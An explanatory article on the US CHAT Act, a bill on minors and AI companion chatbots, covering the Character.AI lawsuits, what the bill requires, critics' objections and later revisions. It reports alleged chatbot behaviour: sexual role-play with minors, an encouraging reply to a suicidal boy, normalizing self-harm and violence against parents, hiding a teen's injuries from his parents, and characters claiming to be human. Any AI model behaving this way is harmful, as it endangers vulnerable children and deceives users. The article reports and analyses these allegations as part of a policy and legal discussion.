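# The CHAT Act: Senator Jon Husted's bill on minors and AI companion chatbots

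## The Character.AI lawsuits and the concern in Congress by September 2025

The Children Harmed by AI Technology Act, or CHAT Act, is a United States Senate bill about minors and AI companion chatbots. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, introduced it on 4 September 2025. It would require the companies behind these chatbots to verify users' ages, get a parent's consent before a minor may use one, and alert the parent when the minor talks about suicide or self-harm. Representative Mike Lawler introduced a House version in January 2026, and Husted and Senator Andy Kim introduced a rewritten bill, CHAT Act 2.0, in July 2026.

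The bill came after almost a year of lawsuits in which parents blamed chatbots for the death or injury of their children. The earliest suits concerned Character.AI, and Husted cited one of them when he announced the bill.

### Companion chatbots and their teenage users

A companion chatbot is an AI program that people talk to for company, by text or by voice. It plays a friend, a lover or a therapist, and it usually has a name and a picture. Technically it hardly differs from a general assistant such as ChatGPT, since both run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a conversation. People use an assistant for a task and leave when it is done, but a companion's maker wants them to grow attached to a character and come back to it. By late 2024 users of Character.AI had made millions of characters, including imitations of parents, girlfriends and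 therapists, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), a report by NPR's Bobby Allyn.

In practice the two kinds of chatbot overlap, because a lonely teenager can confide in ChatGPT as easily as in a character, and this makes the users hard to count. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that 72% had used an AI companion. About half were regular users, according to the nonprofit's own announcement, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025).

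The 72% figure covers many more people than the customers of companion apps, because the questionnaire in Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) counted ChatGPT and Claude whenever a teenager used them as companions. It excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions. The number was so high that Michael Robb, the researcher behind the survey, wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models underneath. Even so, he told Education Week (2025), "it's likely still a lot of kids."

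In June 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) released a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, in which 86% used AI and nearly a quarter did so every day. More than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety. These figures cover AI in general and do not measure companionship, so they do not show whether the 72% has since risen or fallen.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

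Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two engineers at Google, left in November 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot they had worked on. They founded Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. The app was free, with a premium version at $9.99 a month, and until the summer of 2024 it was rated suitable for children 12 and over. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed their company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

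Sewell Setzer III, a boy from Florida, started using the app in April 2023 and died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, sued Character Technologies, the two founders and Google in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024. She described the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), as the first wrongful death suit in the country against an AI company over a suicide.

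Garcia alleged that her son had become dependent on chatbots modeled on characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and that the conversations had turned romantic and sexual. He withdrew to his room and left his basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and attributed his troubles to social media. Five days before his death, his parents confiscated his phone. He found it again and wrote to the Daenerys character that he could come home to her right now, and the reply was "please do my sweet king."

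Those last messages don't mention suicide, and a filter that looks for words about it might well have missed them. But Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told senators that Sewell had earlier confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, and that the platform had no way to notify an adult.

Her lawyers aimed most of the suit at the app's design. American courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products, so a claim that the chatbot's sentences were defective would have been unlikely to succeed. The lawyers objected to the lack of an age check, the lack of an option to block indecent content, and the human mannerisms of the characters, which stuttered, appeared to type and in many cases insisted that they were real people.

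Character Technologies argued in court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim, because its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. It also argued that product liability did not apply because the app was a service, and that it had owed Sewell no legal duty. Outside court, the company said, "We care deeply about the safety of our users," in a statement quoted in an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center at MTSU. It also introduced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention hotline when a conversation turns to self-harm.

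### The speech ruling of May 2025

In an order filed on 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the order does not establish what happened to Sewell or why.

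On free speech, Conway first allowed the company to invoke its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once allowed a beer vendor to defend the rights of customers whom a state law barred from buying beer. She then asked whether what those users received was speech. The company had compared its characters with characters in video games and with people on social media, both of which the Constitution protects. Conway thought the company had asserted a likeness without showing how a language model's output was like a game or a post.

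Conway relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about content moderation. Barrett reasoned that when a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out their own expressive choice. But she asked whether any human being makes such a choice when the owners tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful." Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage."

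The ruling was narrower than some coverage suggested. Courthouse News reported that the judge had said the company's language models are not speech, but she had only declined to rule that their output is speech. A fuller argument from the company later in the case could have changed the result.

The rest of the order mostly favored Garcia. Conway accepted the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed, including those against Google as an alleged component supplier and accomplice.

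### The Texas suit and Husted's version of it

The same lawyers filed a second suit, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), in a federal court in Texas on 9 December 2024 for two families, whom the court papers identify by initials. J.F., a 17-year-old with autism, had started using Character.AI at 15. According to the complaint, he lost twenty pounds within months, began to harm himself after a character described doing the same, and hit and bit his mother when she took his phone away. One character talked him out of showing his injuries to his parents. The lawyers conceded that the responses were uneven, as another character asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and to call a hotline first.

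His parents limited his screen time and had set Apple's parental controls to block apps rated above 12+. Character.AI was rated 12+, so he could download it without asking them. The other child, B.R., was 9 when she first used the app and 11 at the time of the suit. Her mother alleged that sexualized conversations over almost two years had led the girl to develop sexualized behavior too early.

Character.AI declined to discuss the suit with NPR but said it had a separate model for teenagers that made suggestive content less likely. Google stressed that it was a separate company.

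Husted used J.F.'s story in his press release of 8 September 2025, *Husted leads bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots, sexual content*. He wrote that a Character.AI chatbot had "encouraged a teenager to kill his parents because they restricted his screen time." The message itself, which the complaint reproduces as a screenshot and Michigan Public transcribed, is less direct. After the teenager complained about his screen time, the chatbot replied that it was sometimes not surprised to see news such as "child kills parents after a decade of physical and emotional abuse," and ended with "I just have no hope for your parents."

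That is an appalling thing to send to an angry boy, and it likens a limit on screen time to years of abuse, but it does not tell him to kill anyone. The lawyers' wording varies. A heading in the complaint uses "encouraged," the text beneath it uses "suggested," and elsewhere they wrote that the chatbot had suggested killing his parents "might be a reasonable response to their rules." They also cited other messages. In one chat, a character modeled on the singer Billie Eilish taunted J.F. about his parents and urged him to "just do something about it," though the quoted passages do not mention killing. Husted used the lawyers' strongest phrase and left out that it was an allegation.

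### How the cases ended

The Texas case made little progress in court. In April 2025 Judge Roy Payne sent the claims to arbitration, a private alternative to trial (MLex, *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims*, 2025). In October a magistrate judge let one child's claims return to court after the arbitrator found that the arbitration clause did not cover them (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025).

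That same month Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters, and it introduced a system to sort users by age. The company claimed that this went further than its competitors had gone (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The ban also went further than Husted's bill, which would let a minor chat if a parent agreed. Lawyers for the families questioned how the company would carry out the policy and worried about how a sudden cutoff would affect children who had grown dependent on their characters.

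On 7 January 2026 the parties disclosed that they had agreed to settle Garcia's case. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The parties did not publish the terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

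So no jury in these cases decided whether a chatbot had caused a child's death, and Conway never returned to the question of speech. Nine months later, Character.AI was bankrupt. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions both the lawsuits and the company's trouble earning revenue.

### August and September 2025

Husted introduced his bill before any of that happened, but after Reuters had reported in August 2025 on an internal Meta rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages.

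Later in August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They claimed ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach." OpenAI denied its product was responsible for his death, and the case was still pending in January 2026, when Nolan wrote about it. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so a law limited to companion chatbots might miss some of the conversations that worried parents most.

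Within a month after the bill was introduced, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and their effects on children and teenagers. It ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to hand over information about how they tested and monitored their products.

On 16 September a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley held a hearing called "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots," at which bereaved parents testified. Garcia asked Congress to require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols, and to ban "romantic or sensual" chatbot output for children. She also wanted parents to have access to their children's data. Character Technologies had refused to let her see her son's final messages, saying they were trade secrets. The issue concerned both parties. *Breaking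 Down The CHAT Act* (Sparzynski and Frei, 2025) quotes Dick Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, calling it "one of the few issues that unites a very diverse caucus."

Ohio's governor appointed Husted to the Senate in January 2025 to fill the seat JD Vance left to become vice president. Before the CHAT Act, Husted had worked on two bills about AI, neither of which dealt with children. The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act addressed AI-enabled fraud and identity theft, and a bill with the Democrat Jacky Rosen would have kept the Chinese AI service DeepSeek off federal devices and networks. He said the purpose of the CHAT Act was "to help parents keep their kids safe."

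## What the 2025 bill would require

S. 2714, the U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act* (2025), has seven short sections. Section 3 contains most of a company's duties, and all of them depend on the definition of a companion chatbot in section 2.

### Which chatbots and companies the bill covers

The bill applies to AI programs that have the "primary purpose of simulating interpersonal or emotional interaction" with a user, or of simulating friendship, companionship or therapy. A program's purpose matters more than how a particular person uses it. Character.AI easily fits this definition. ChatGPT is a harder case, since OpenAI can argue that it built a general assistant. But "interpersonal" is a loose word, and any program that converses like a person arguably simulates interpersonal interaction. The bill makes no exception for customer service or video game chatbots, which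 CHAT Act 2.0 would exclude, according to a July 2026 announcement by the Office of Sen. Jon Husted (2026).

A "covered entity" is anyone who owns or operates a companion chatbot or "otherwise makes available" one to people in the United States. The bill sets no minimum size, so a student who puts a companion chatbot online would have the same duties as Meta. "Otherwise makes available" might also cover a website or app store that offers another company's chatbot, and the bill doesn't divide the duties between the two companies.

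### Accounts and age checks

The bill would require anyone using a companion chatbot to have an account. When someone opened an account, the company would have to ask for the person's age and verify it.

On the day the law took effect, the company would also have to freeze every existing account, including those of adults. To restore an account, its owner would have to provide verifiable age information, which the company would use to classify the owner as a minor or an adult. The bill makes no exception for customers whose ages the company has already checked, so read literally, it would require the company to freeze their accounts too.

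The company may choose how to verify ages, as long as its method is commercially available and "reasonably designed to ensure accuracy." Sparzynski and Frei call this standard vague. Checking an identity document or scanning a face could presumably meet it, but asking users to type their date of birth presumably could not, because they could enter a false one.

The bill puts everyone under 18 in a single group, so the same rules would apply to a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old. The U.S. Senate's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025), a bill with very similar wording that Senator Mike Lee introduced four months before Husted's, sorts users into four age groups.

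A company could collect, use and store age information only as far as "strictly necessary" to verify age, obtain a parent's consent or keep compliance records. The need to keep records could justify storing a lot of information, and the bill sets no deadline for deletion. Lee's bill has almost the same limit but also requires safeguards such as encryption. Husted's limit covers only age information "provided by a user," so it may not cover the documents a parent submits to prove their relationship to the child, and it does not cover conversations with the chatbot.

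In his press release, Sen. Jon Husted wrote that this limit would protect users from having sensitive information "exposed to the platform itself." But the bill allows the platform to do the checking, in which case the platform sees whatever its users send. The copy of the *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act* on Husted's website has the same wording as the bill he introduced, so an earlier draft doesn't explain this or the other differences between the release and the bill.

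### Parents' consent and sexual content

If the age check finds that a user is a minor, the company must require the minor's account to be linked to a parental account that the company has verified. It must then obtain "verifiable parental consent" from the holder of that account before the minor may chat. Although the press release describes the parent as the one who "registers" the child's account, under the bill's text a child could register alone and the parent would approve afterwards.

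The bill does not define "parental account" or "verifiable parental consent", so it is unclear, for instance, whether the company must verify that the account holder is an adult or that they are the child's parent. Lee's bill defines both terms. A parental account belongs to someone the app store has determined is at least 18, and consent is an informed agreement that the parent gives after reading how the app handles personal data.

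A company might look for guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* (2013), which already requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children. The method must be reasonably calculated to ensure that the person consenting is the parent. Accepted methods include a signed form, a card payment that the bank reports to the cardholder, a call to trained staff, or an identity document that the company checks against a database and promptly deletes. The FTC could recommend the same methods for chatbots, but the COPPA rule protects only children under 13, and Husted's bill does not refer to it.

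Parents would have little control after consenting. Megan Garcia asked Congress to give parents access to the conversations, but the bill would not do so, and it has no procedure for withdrawing consent.

Even with a parent's consent, the company must block a minor from "any companion AI chatbot that engages in sexually explicit communication." On a plain reading, this applies to the whole chatbot, so a company that deletes explicit messages from a teenager's chat has not complied if the chatbot still engages in such communication. The clause doesn't say with whom, so an app that allows explicit conversations between its characters and adults might have to exclude minors altogether or build them a separate program.

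The bill defines a chatbot as a "system or program," which could mean an app with millions of characters or each character in it. If each character counts as a chatbot, the company could block only the explicit ones. It is also unclear whether a chatbot "engages in" explicit communication after one lapse or only if it does so regularly.

What counts as sexually explicit is also uncertain, because the bill takes part of its definition from a paragraph of federal child pornography law that Congress wrote for computer-generated images. The bill covers material that "describes, depicts, or encourages" sexually explicit conduct, and it refers to the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* for the meaning of that conduct. The paragraph it cites covers "graphic" sexual intercourse, for example, and a depiction is graphic if a viewer can see any part of the genitals or pubic area.

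A text chat has no viewer in that sense. A court could rule that "describes" plainly refers to words and give "graphic" its everyday meaning, which is probably what Husted intended. Even so, the definition would not cover a chatbot that romantically pursues a 13-year-old without describing sex, which would remain legal with a parent's consent.

### Monitoring and the popup

Companies would have to monitor conversations for "suicidal ideation," which the bill defines as dialogue in which a minor expresses thoughts of self-harm or suicide. When they find it, they must immediately inform the holder of the parental account and give contact information for the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline to both the minor and the parental account. The hotline became the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in July 2022, though the old number still works, according to *988 Frequently Asked Questions*, a page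 by SAMHSA, the federal agency for mental health services.

The bill's definition of suicidal ideation mentions only minors, so a company would not have to give the hotline's details to an adult who tells a companion that he wants to die. In the press release, however, Husted promised them to "any user" who discusses suicide or self-harm, and Sparzynski and Frei also describe the duty as applying to users in general. A company might well show everyone the number anyway, since that is easier than first separating minors from adults.

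The duty to notify parents also depends on what the minor writes. If a character brings up self-harm, as one allegedly did with J.F. in the Texas case, the company has to tell the parents only once the minor also expresses thoughts of self-harm. Apart from its rule on sexual content, the bill doesn't restrict what a chatbot may reply. It wouldn't require the company to block the message Husted cited, about children who kill their parents, or to notify parents about it. The consent rule might have helped J.F.'s parents more, because he could download the app without asking them.

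The bill would require a popup at the start of each conversation, and at least every 60 minutes after that, telling users of any age that they are not talking with a human. Husted's release says the popup would also state that all of the chatbot's statements and characters are AI-generated, but the bill's text does not require this. The bill's definition of a popup requires a visible notification on the user's screen, with no allowance for companions that lack one, such as a chatbot that speaks through a stuffed toy.

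### A 15-year-old's account, from the freeze to a three-hour chat

If the president had signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the FTC's guidance would be due by 30 June and the duties would begin on 1 January 2028. A 15-year-old girl might already have an account with a companion app when the duties began.

| When | What happens | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | The law takes effect | Freeze her account |
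| A week later | She asks to have it back | Obtain age information from her that it can verify, and classify her as a minor |
| Before she can chat | Her father opens an account | Verify his account, link hers to it, get his consent, and block her from any chatbot that engages in sexually explicit communication |
| 7:00 p.m. | She starts a conversation | Show the popup and monitor what she writes |
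| 8:00 p.m. | She is still chatting | Show the popup again |
| 8:20 p.m. | She writes that she has thought about cutting herself | Inform her father immediately, and give the lifeline's contact details to her and to his account |
| 9:00 p.m. | She is still chatting | Show the popup a third time |
| 10:00 p.m. | She logs off | Nothing further |

Between 8:20 and 10:00, the company may let the conversation continue without pausing the chatbot, steering it away from the subject, bringing in a human or calling emergency services. The bill relies on the father to read the notice and act on it, and makes no exception for a girl who is afraid of her father.

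If she mentioned self-harm again at 9:30, it is doubtful whether the company would have to notify him a second time. It must report "any interaction" that involves suicidal ideation. In the popup clause, an "interaction" is evidently a whole conversation, since it has a beginning and can last for hours. If the word means the same in both places, a single notice at 8:20 might cover the whole evening.

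### Enforcement

The FTC would have 180 days from enactment to issue guidance on how to comply. The guidance would not be binding. In an enforcement case, the agency would have to allege that a company broke a specific provision of the law, not just that it departed from the guidance. But a company could cite the guidance as evidence that it had complied.

A violation would count as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, so the agency could seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (Code of Federal Regulations, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). The government normally raises this maximum each year for inflation. But White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026) to keep the 2025 amounts, because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of the necessary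 price data.

That is the most the FTC can seek in litigation for one violation, according to National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026), and courts can award less. The agency must show that the company knew its conduct broke the rule, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew. The judge then considers factors such as the company's culpability, record and ability to pay.

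Husted's bill doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If a court counted each account separately, a company that left 1,000 accounts unfrozen would face a maximum penalty of about $53 million. Each further day of a continuing failure can also count as a new violation.

The FTC would have only its usual jurisdiction, which excludes some nonprofits. State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents for a court order to stop violations or for damages and restitution. They would normally have to notify the FTC first, and the FTC could join the case. While an FTC case against a company was pending, no state could sue that company under the law for the same violation. The bill states that attorneys general "may" sue, although Husted's press release describes them as "required" to enforce the law.

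Parents could not sue under the law themselves, because no clause gives them that right. They would keep the claims they already have, including defective-product claims like the one Garcia brought.

The bill also has no preemption clause, so state laws on chatbots would remain in force unless they conflicted with it. Sparzynski and Frei worry that companies would face conflicting duties from state to state and that startups would struggle with the cost. Lee's bill, by contrast, would prohibit states from keeping any law "related to" its provisions.

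### The safe harbor

Under section 6, a company is not liable if it can show that it relied in good faith on age information the user provided, complied with the FTC's guidance, and reasonably conformed to accepted standards for age verification, applying them consistently. A company must meet all three conditions to qualify for this protection.

This gives the guidance more weight than it seems to have in section 4. The FTC could not punish a company merely for ignoring the guidance, but that company would lose the safe harbor. If the FTC never issued guidance, a company would probably have no way to show that it had complied.

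The safe harbor is oddly broad. Two of its three conditions concern only age checks, yet a company that meets all three is not liable for "a violation of this Act," which on its face means any violation. If the FTC's guidance covers notices to parents, a company with excellent age checks that ignored a girl's message about suicide probably could not claim the safe harbor, because it would have failed to follow the guidance. If the guidance covered only age checks, the company would have a real argument for protection.

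The condition that the company rely on the user's own information is even stranger, because section 3 requires the company to verify that information. Taken alone, the condition could excuse a company that believed whatever birthday a child typed in. The duty to follow accepted standards for age verification makes that reading unlikely, unless the industry's accepted standards are very weak. A more sensible reading is that "age information" includes documents and photographs, and that the clause protects a company deceived by a convincing fake.

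Lee's bill may explain the wording, since its safe harbor has the same three-part structure. That safe harbor protects app developers who rely in good faith on age data from an app store, which makes sense because the store has checked the customer's age and the developer has not. Under Husted's bill, the company relies on information from the user and must also check it.

The 15-year-old might, for example, use her older sister's identity card to pass as 19. The duties to involve a parent begin only when the age check "determines" that a user is a minor, so the company would not ask for her father's account or tell him if she wrote about self-harm. She would still be a minor under the bill's definition, and the company would still have to respond to such a message by giving her the lifeline's details. If it failed to because it took her for an adult, it could invoke the safe harbor.

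## Support, objections and two rewritten versions, September 2025 to July 2026

In support of the bill, Senator Jon Husted wrote that some AI products put children at risk and that adults, including "corporate creators," have a duty to step in when a chatbot shows a child explicit content or encourages harmful behavior. Representative Lawler made much the same argument for the House version in January 2026, saying in a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases that parents deserve "peace of mind" about the AI their children talk to.

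The only outside endorsement in Husted's release came from Count on Mothers, a research firm that surveys American mothers and passes the results to legislators. Its founder, Jennifer Bransford, said that 97% of U.S. mothers want the federal government to make tech companies prevent and reduce harm to minors, including by preventing suicide and protecting them from exploitation.

The release does not give the survey's date or sample size. Count on Mothers recruited respondents for *Mothers’ Views on the U.S. Education Climate*, its 2024 survey of 669 mothers about schools, through Google advertisements and Instagram groups. It also encouraged mothers to pass the questionnaire on, then collected extra responses to balance the sample. If it used the same method for the 97% figure, that figure may overstate agreement, because mothers who already worry about a subject are more likely to answer.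 The question's wording matters more, because a mother can want the federal government to protect children and still refuse to photograph her driver's license for a chatbot company. Bransford added that mothers "overwhelmingly" support age verification, but she gave no number.

The firm's later survey on AI, of 2,290 mothers, ran in October and November 2025, too late to be the source of the 97%. *Moms Across the Political Spectrum Urge Caution on AI in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that about two-thirds named unsafe or inappropriate content as a top concern. Support for age checks in general seems to be wide. Fortune (2026) reported on a February survey of 1,000 American adults, who overwhelmingly favored age verification laws, although almost all doubted that the laws would work.

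On 16 September 2025, within two weeks of the bill's introduction, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance and twelve other organizations wrote to Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, to oppose it. R Street Institute (2025), a think tank that signed the letter, published it. The other signers included the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. *Tech-backed think tanks join on letter opposing Senate chatbot bill*, a news report that R Street also posted, describes the signers as tech-backed, though a child safety organization, Stop Child Predators, also signed.

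### Which chatbots count as companions

The signers called the bill's definition of a companion chatbot "hopelessly broad." They wrote that because of the word "interpersonal," it would cover ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and could also cover Siri, Amazon's Echo, customer service chats and video game characters.

David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance wrote in *Jon Husted’s AI age verification bill is dangerous for children’s privacy* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that a Google search takes stilted keywords and returns links, whereas ChatGPT simulates conversation, which is interpersonal by nature.

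This is a fair reading of "interpersonal," but it leaves out "primary purpose." Siri talks in order to set an alarm or send a message, and a court would probably see the talking as a means to those ends. Duolingo is a better example, given in *The CHAT Act*, a critique by Consumer Choice Center, another signer. The language app sells a chatbot for practicing conversation, and that feature's whole purpose is to simulate a conversation with a person. Sparzynski and Frei, who did not sign the letter, also thought the definition might cover Duolingo and ChatGPT.

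The bill's sponsors answered by changing the text. The House version, in a draft dated five weeks after the letter, deletes "interpersonal" and adds three exclusions:

- bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis, internal research or technical assistance;
- video game bots that can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex;
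- stand-alone voice devices that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to elicit emotional responses.

These exclusions cover most of the letter's examples. The third fits an Echo better than Siri, which runs on a phone. ChatGPT is not excluded because people do not use it "only" for productivity, so OpenAI would still have to argue that emotional interaction is not ChatGPT's primary purpose. Lawler left the rest of the bill almost unchanged, including the account freeze and the safe harbor.

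CHAT Act 2.0 keeps similar exclusions, which Sen. Jon Husted's *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (2026) presents as an answer to "several industry concerns." But it restores the word "interpersonal" and requires that the chatbot simulate such interaction "across multiple interactions." The new bill also explicitly covers educational chatbots. Critics had cited the coverage of Duolingo's practice partner as an absurd result of loose drafting, but the new bill would probably cover it intentionally, with lighter duties.

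### Identity documents and data breaches

The signers mainly objected to age verification itself. Companies usually check ages with identity documents or face scans, and the signers expected those records to end up in large databases that criminals would break into.

Some of their evidence is only loosely related to age checks. They cited an Experian estimate that 25% of children will be victims of identity fraud or theft by age 18, and a Duke University finding that more than four in five companies say they have been hacked. These figures suggest that the risk is real, but they don't measure how much age checks add to it.

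Their examples of actual breaches are stronger. Outabox, which provided facial recognition to businesses, lost more than a million consumer records in 2024, and criminals also attacked AU10TIX, which verifies identities for Uber, TikTok and LinkedIn. TeaOnHer, a small dating-gossip app, left users' driver's licenses and selfies publicly accessible, and journalists found them in about ten minutes. Sparzynski and Frei reported that Discord suffered a breach soon after the letter, exposing identity photos it had used for age checks. They also described a leak from two AI companion apps that exposed intimate conversations and other content from 400,000 users. That leak included no identity documents, but under the CHAT Act a company might have stored documents linking each conversation to a legal name.

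Husted replied by citing the clause that limits age information to what is "strictly necessary." The clause would stop a company from using a teenager's passport photo for advertising, but it would not stop someone from stealing the photo, and the bill sets no deadline for deleting the data. The Consumer Choice Center said that even the strictly necessary data is extremely sensitive. A company could reduce the danger by hiring an outside verifier that reports only "adult" or "minor" and then deletes the document. The bill allows this but does not require it.

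The signers also argued that parents would have to prove their relationship to the child, which would "inevitably" mean more intrusive data collection. That is too strong, since even the COPPA rule accepts a card payment, which doesn't prove parenthood. The bill leaves companies and the FTC to choose between a check that a determined child can evade with a borrowed card and one that requires something like a birth certificate.

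The signers cited Britain as evidence that users understand these risks. When age checks under its Online Safety Act began in 2025, many people downloaded virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Proton VPN reported a 1,400% surge in new registrations, and NordVPN a 1,000% increase in purchases. Both figures come from companies that sell VPNs, and they don't show how many people were involved or distinguish adults who feared for their data from teenagers who wanted to get past the check. Still, they make it likely that some American users would evade the CHAT Act the same way, because a chatbot company that saw a foreign connection might not ask for proof of age.

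The House version repeats the data clause word for word. CHAT Act 2.0 would require much less proof of identity, which removes much of the danger, but it also drops the "strictly necessary" limit. It would instead bar companies from targeting advertisements at minors based on their conversations or inferred emotions, and require verifiable parental consent before companies sell or share a minor's data. Minors themselves could delete their conversation history and get confirmation of the deletion, so a teenager could apparently erase a chat before a parent read it.

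Finally, the signers argued that the bill could hurt competition, because large companies can absorb compliance costs that might put small ones out of business. Neither rewrite exempts small companies. Instead of the bill, the signers recommended existing consumer law and public education, and the Consumer Choice Center wanted courts to develop the law case by case. The case for relying on courts weakened in January 2026, when a settlement ended Garcia's suit, one of those most likely to set a precedent.

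### The First Amendment

The 2025 bill's age checks, block on sexual content and hourly popup raise free speech questions. These depend partly on whether a chatbot's output is speech, which Judge Conway left undecided in May 2025. Even if it is not, users' own messages are speech, and requiring people to identify themselves before writing them burdens those users. The Consumer Choice Center warned that losing anonymity would have a chilling effect, meaning people would avoid lawful conversations for fear of exposure.

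The most relevant precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. In June 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that a state may keep such material from minors and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do it. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

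The opponents' letter quotes Justice Samuel Alito from the oral argument in that case: "There have been hacks of everything." Despite this concern about breaches, Alito later voted with the majority to uphold the Texas law.

The ruling makes it hard to argue that age verification always violates the First Amendment. It does not settle whether Congress may require it here, because the Texas law covered pornography sites, while the CHAT Act would make adults prove their age to discuss any topic with a companion chatbot. Minors have no constitutional right to see pornography, but they do have a right to much other speech, and the bill would require a 17-year-old to get a parent's permission before discussing any of it with a companion chatbot. A court could well apply a stricter test for these reasons. The government would answer that the product encourages a dangerous attachment whatever the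 topic, much as Garcia's lawyers challenged the app's design rather than its words.

The block on sexual content is closer to what the Court approved, but the Texas law covered only material that lacks serious value for minors. Husted's definition has no such condition, so it might cover a frank answer to a teenager's question about sex. Sparzynski and Frei expected challenges to the content limits for several reasons, including this one and the widely held view that AI-generated text is protected speech.

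The popup is easier to defend. Forcing a company to make a statement can violate the First Amendment, and critics raised that objection to a similar notice in a California law. But the popup states a plain fact, that the chatbot is not human, and Sparzynski and Frei thought the aim of protecting children might justify the requirement.

The House version's only change affecting speech is the number of chatbots covered. CHAT Act 2.0 weakens the age check and requires the not-human notice only for minors, but it regulates much more of what chatbots may say.

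### The three tiers of CHAT Act 2.0

The U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* starts with duties that apply to every companion chatbot. A company must take "reasonable measures" to prevent its chatbot from:

- encouraging or normalizing self-harm, suicide or physical violence;
- having sexually explicit conversations with a minor;
- misleading a minor into believing it is human;
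- claiming to be a licensed medical or mental health professional;
- creating emotional dependency or simulating a romance with a minor;
- facilitating child sexual abuse material.

Husted's press release says the bill would "prohibit" such behavior. But under the bill's text, a company that took reasonable precautions would not violate this section if its chatbot behaved this way anyway.

These duties address the conduct described in the lawsuits better than the 2025 bill did. The message to J.F. about children who kill their parents arguably normalized violence, and Sewell Setzer's Daenerys character simulated a romance. The duties are also easier to attack as censorship, because the one on "normalizing" violence could cover a war novel and protects adults as well as minors.

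The bill then assigns each chatbot to a tier based on how its company markets it or how people "reasonably" use it. The intervals below are the longest the bill allows, and only minors get the notices and reminders.

| | Tier I: educational | Tier II: companion | Tier III: therapeutic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that it is not human | Every 180 minutes | Every 60 minutes | Every 60 minutes |
| Reminder to take a break | None | Every 90 minutes | Every 60 minutes |
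| Memory of a minor's past chats | No special rule | Banned, except as needed to comply with the law | No special rule |
| Use by minors | Allowed | Allowed | Only under a licensed medical or mental health professional |
| Crisis protocol | None | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the minor to 988 | The same, with referral to licensed professionals too |

The memory ban is the boldest of these rules. A companion that remembers a teenager's birthday, quarrels and secrets feels more like a friend, and it is harder to get attached to one that starts over each evening. But without a history, a chatbot also can't detect that a girl has sounded worse every night for a week. The exception for compliance might let the company keep enough data to detect this, but the bill isn't explicit about it.

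In tiers II and III, the chatbot must not provide crisis counseling or "de-escalation services" to a minor. It must refer the minor elsewhere, and the company must notify a parent without unreasonable delay. The bill doesn't define de-escalation, so a cautious company might have its chatbot give the 988 number and say nothing comforting. A child who has just confided in the chatbot could feel rejected by that response.

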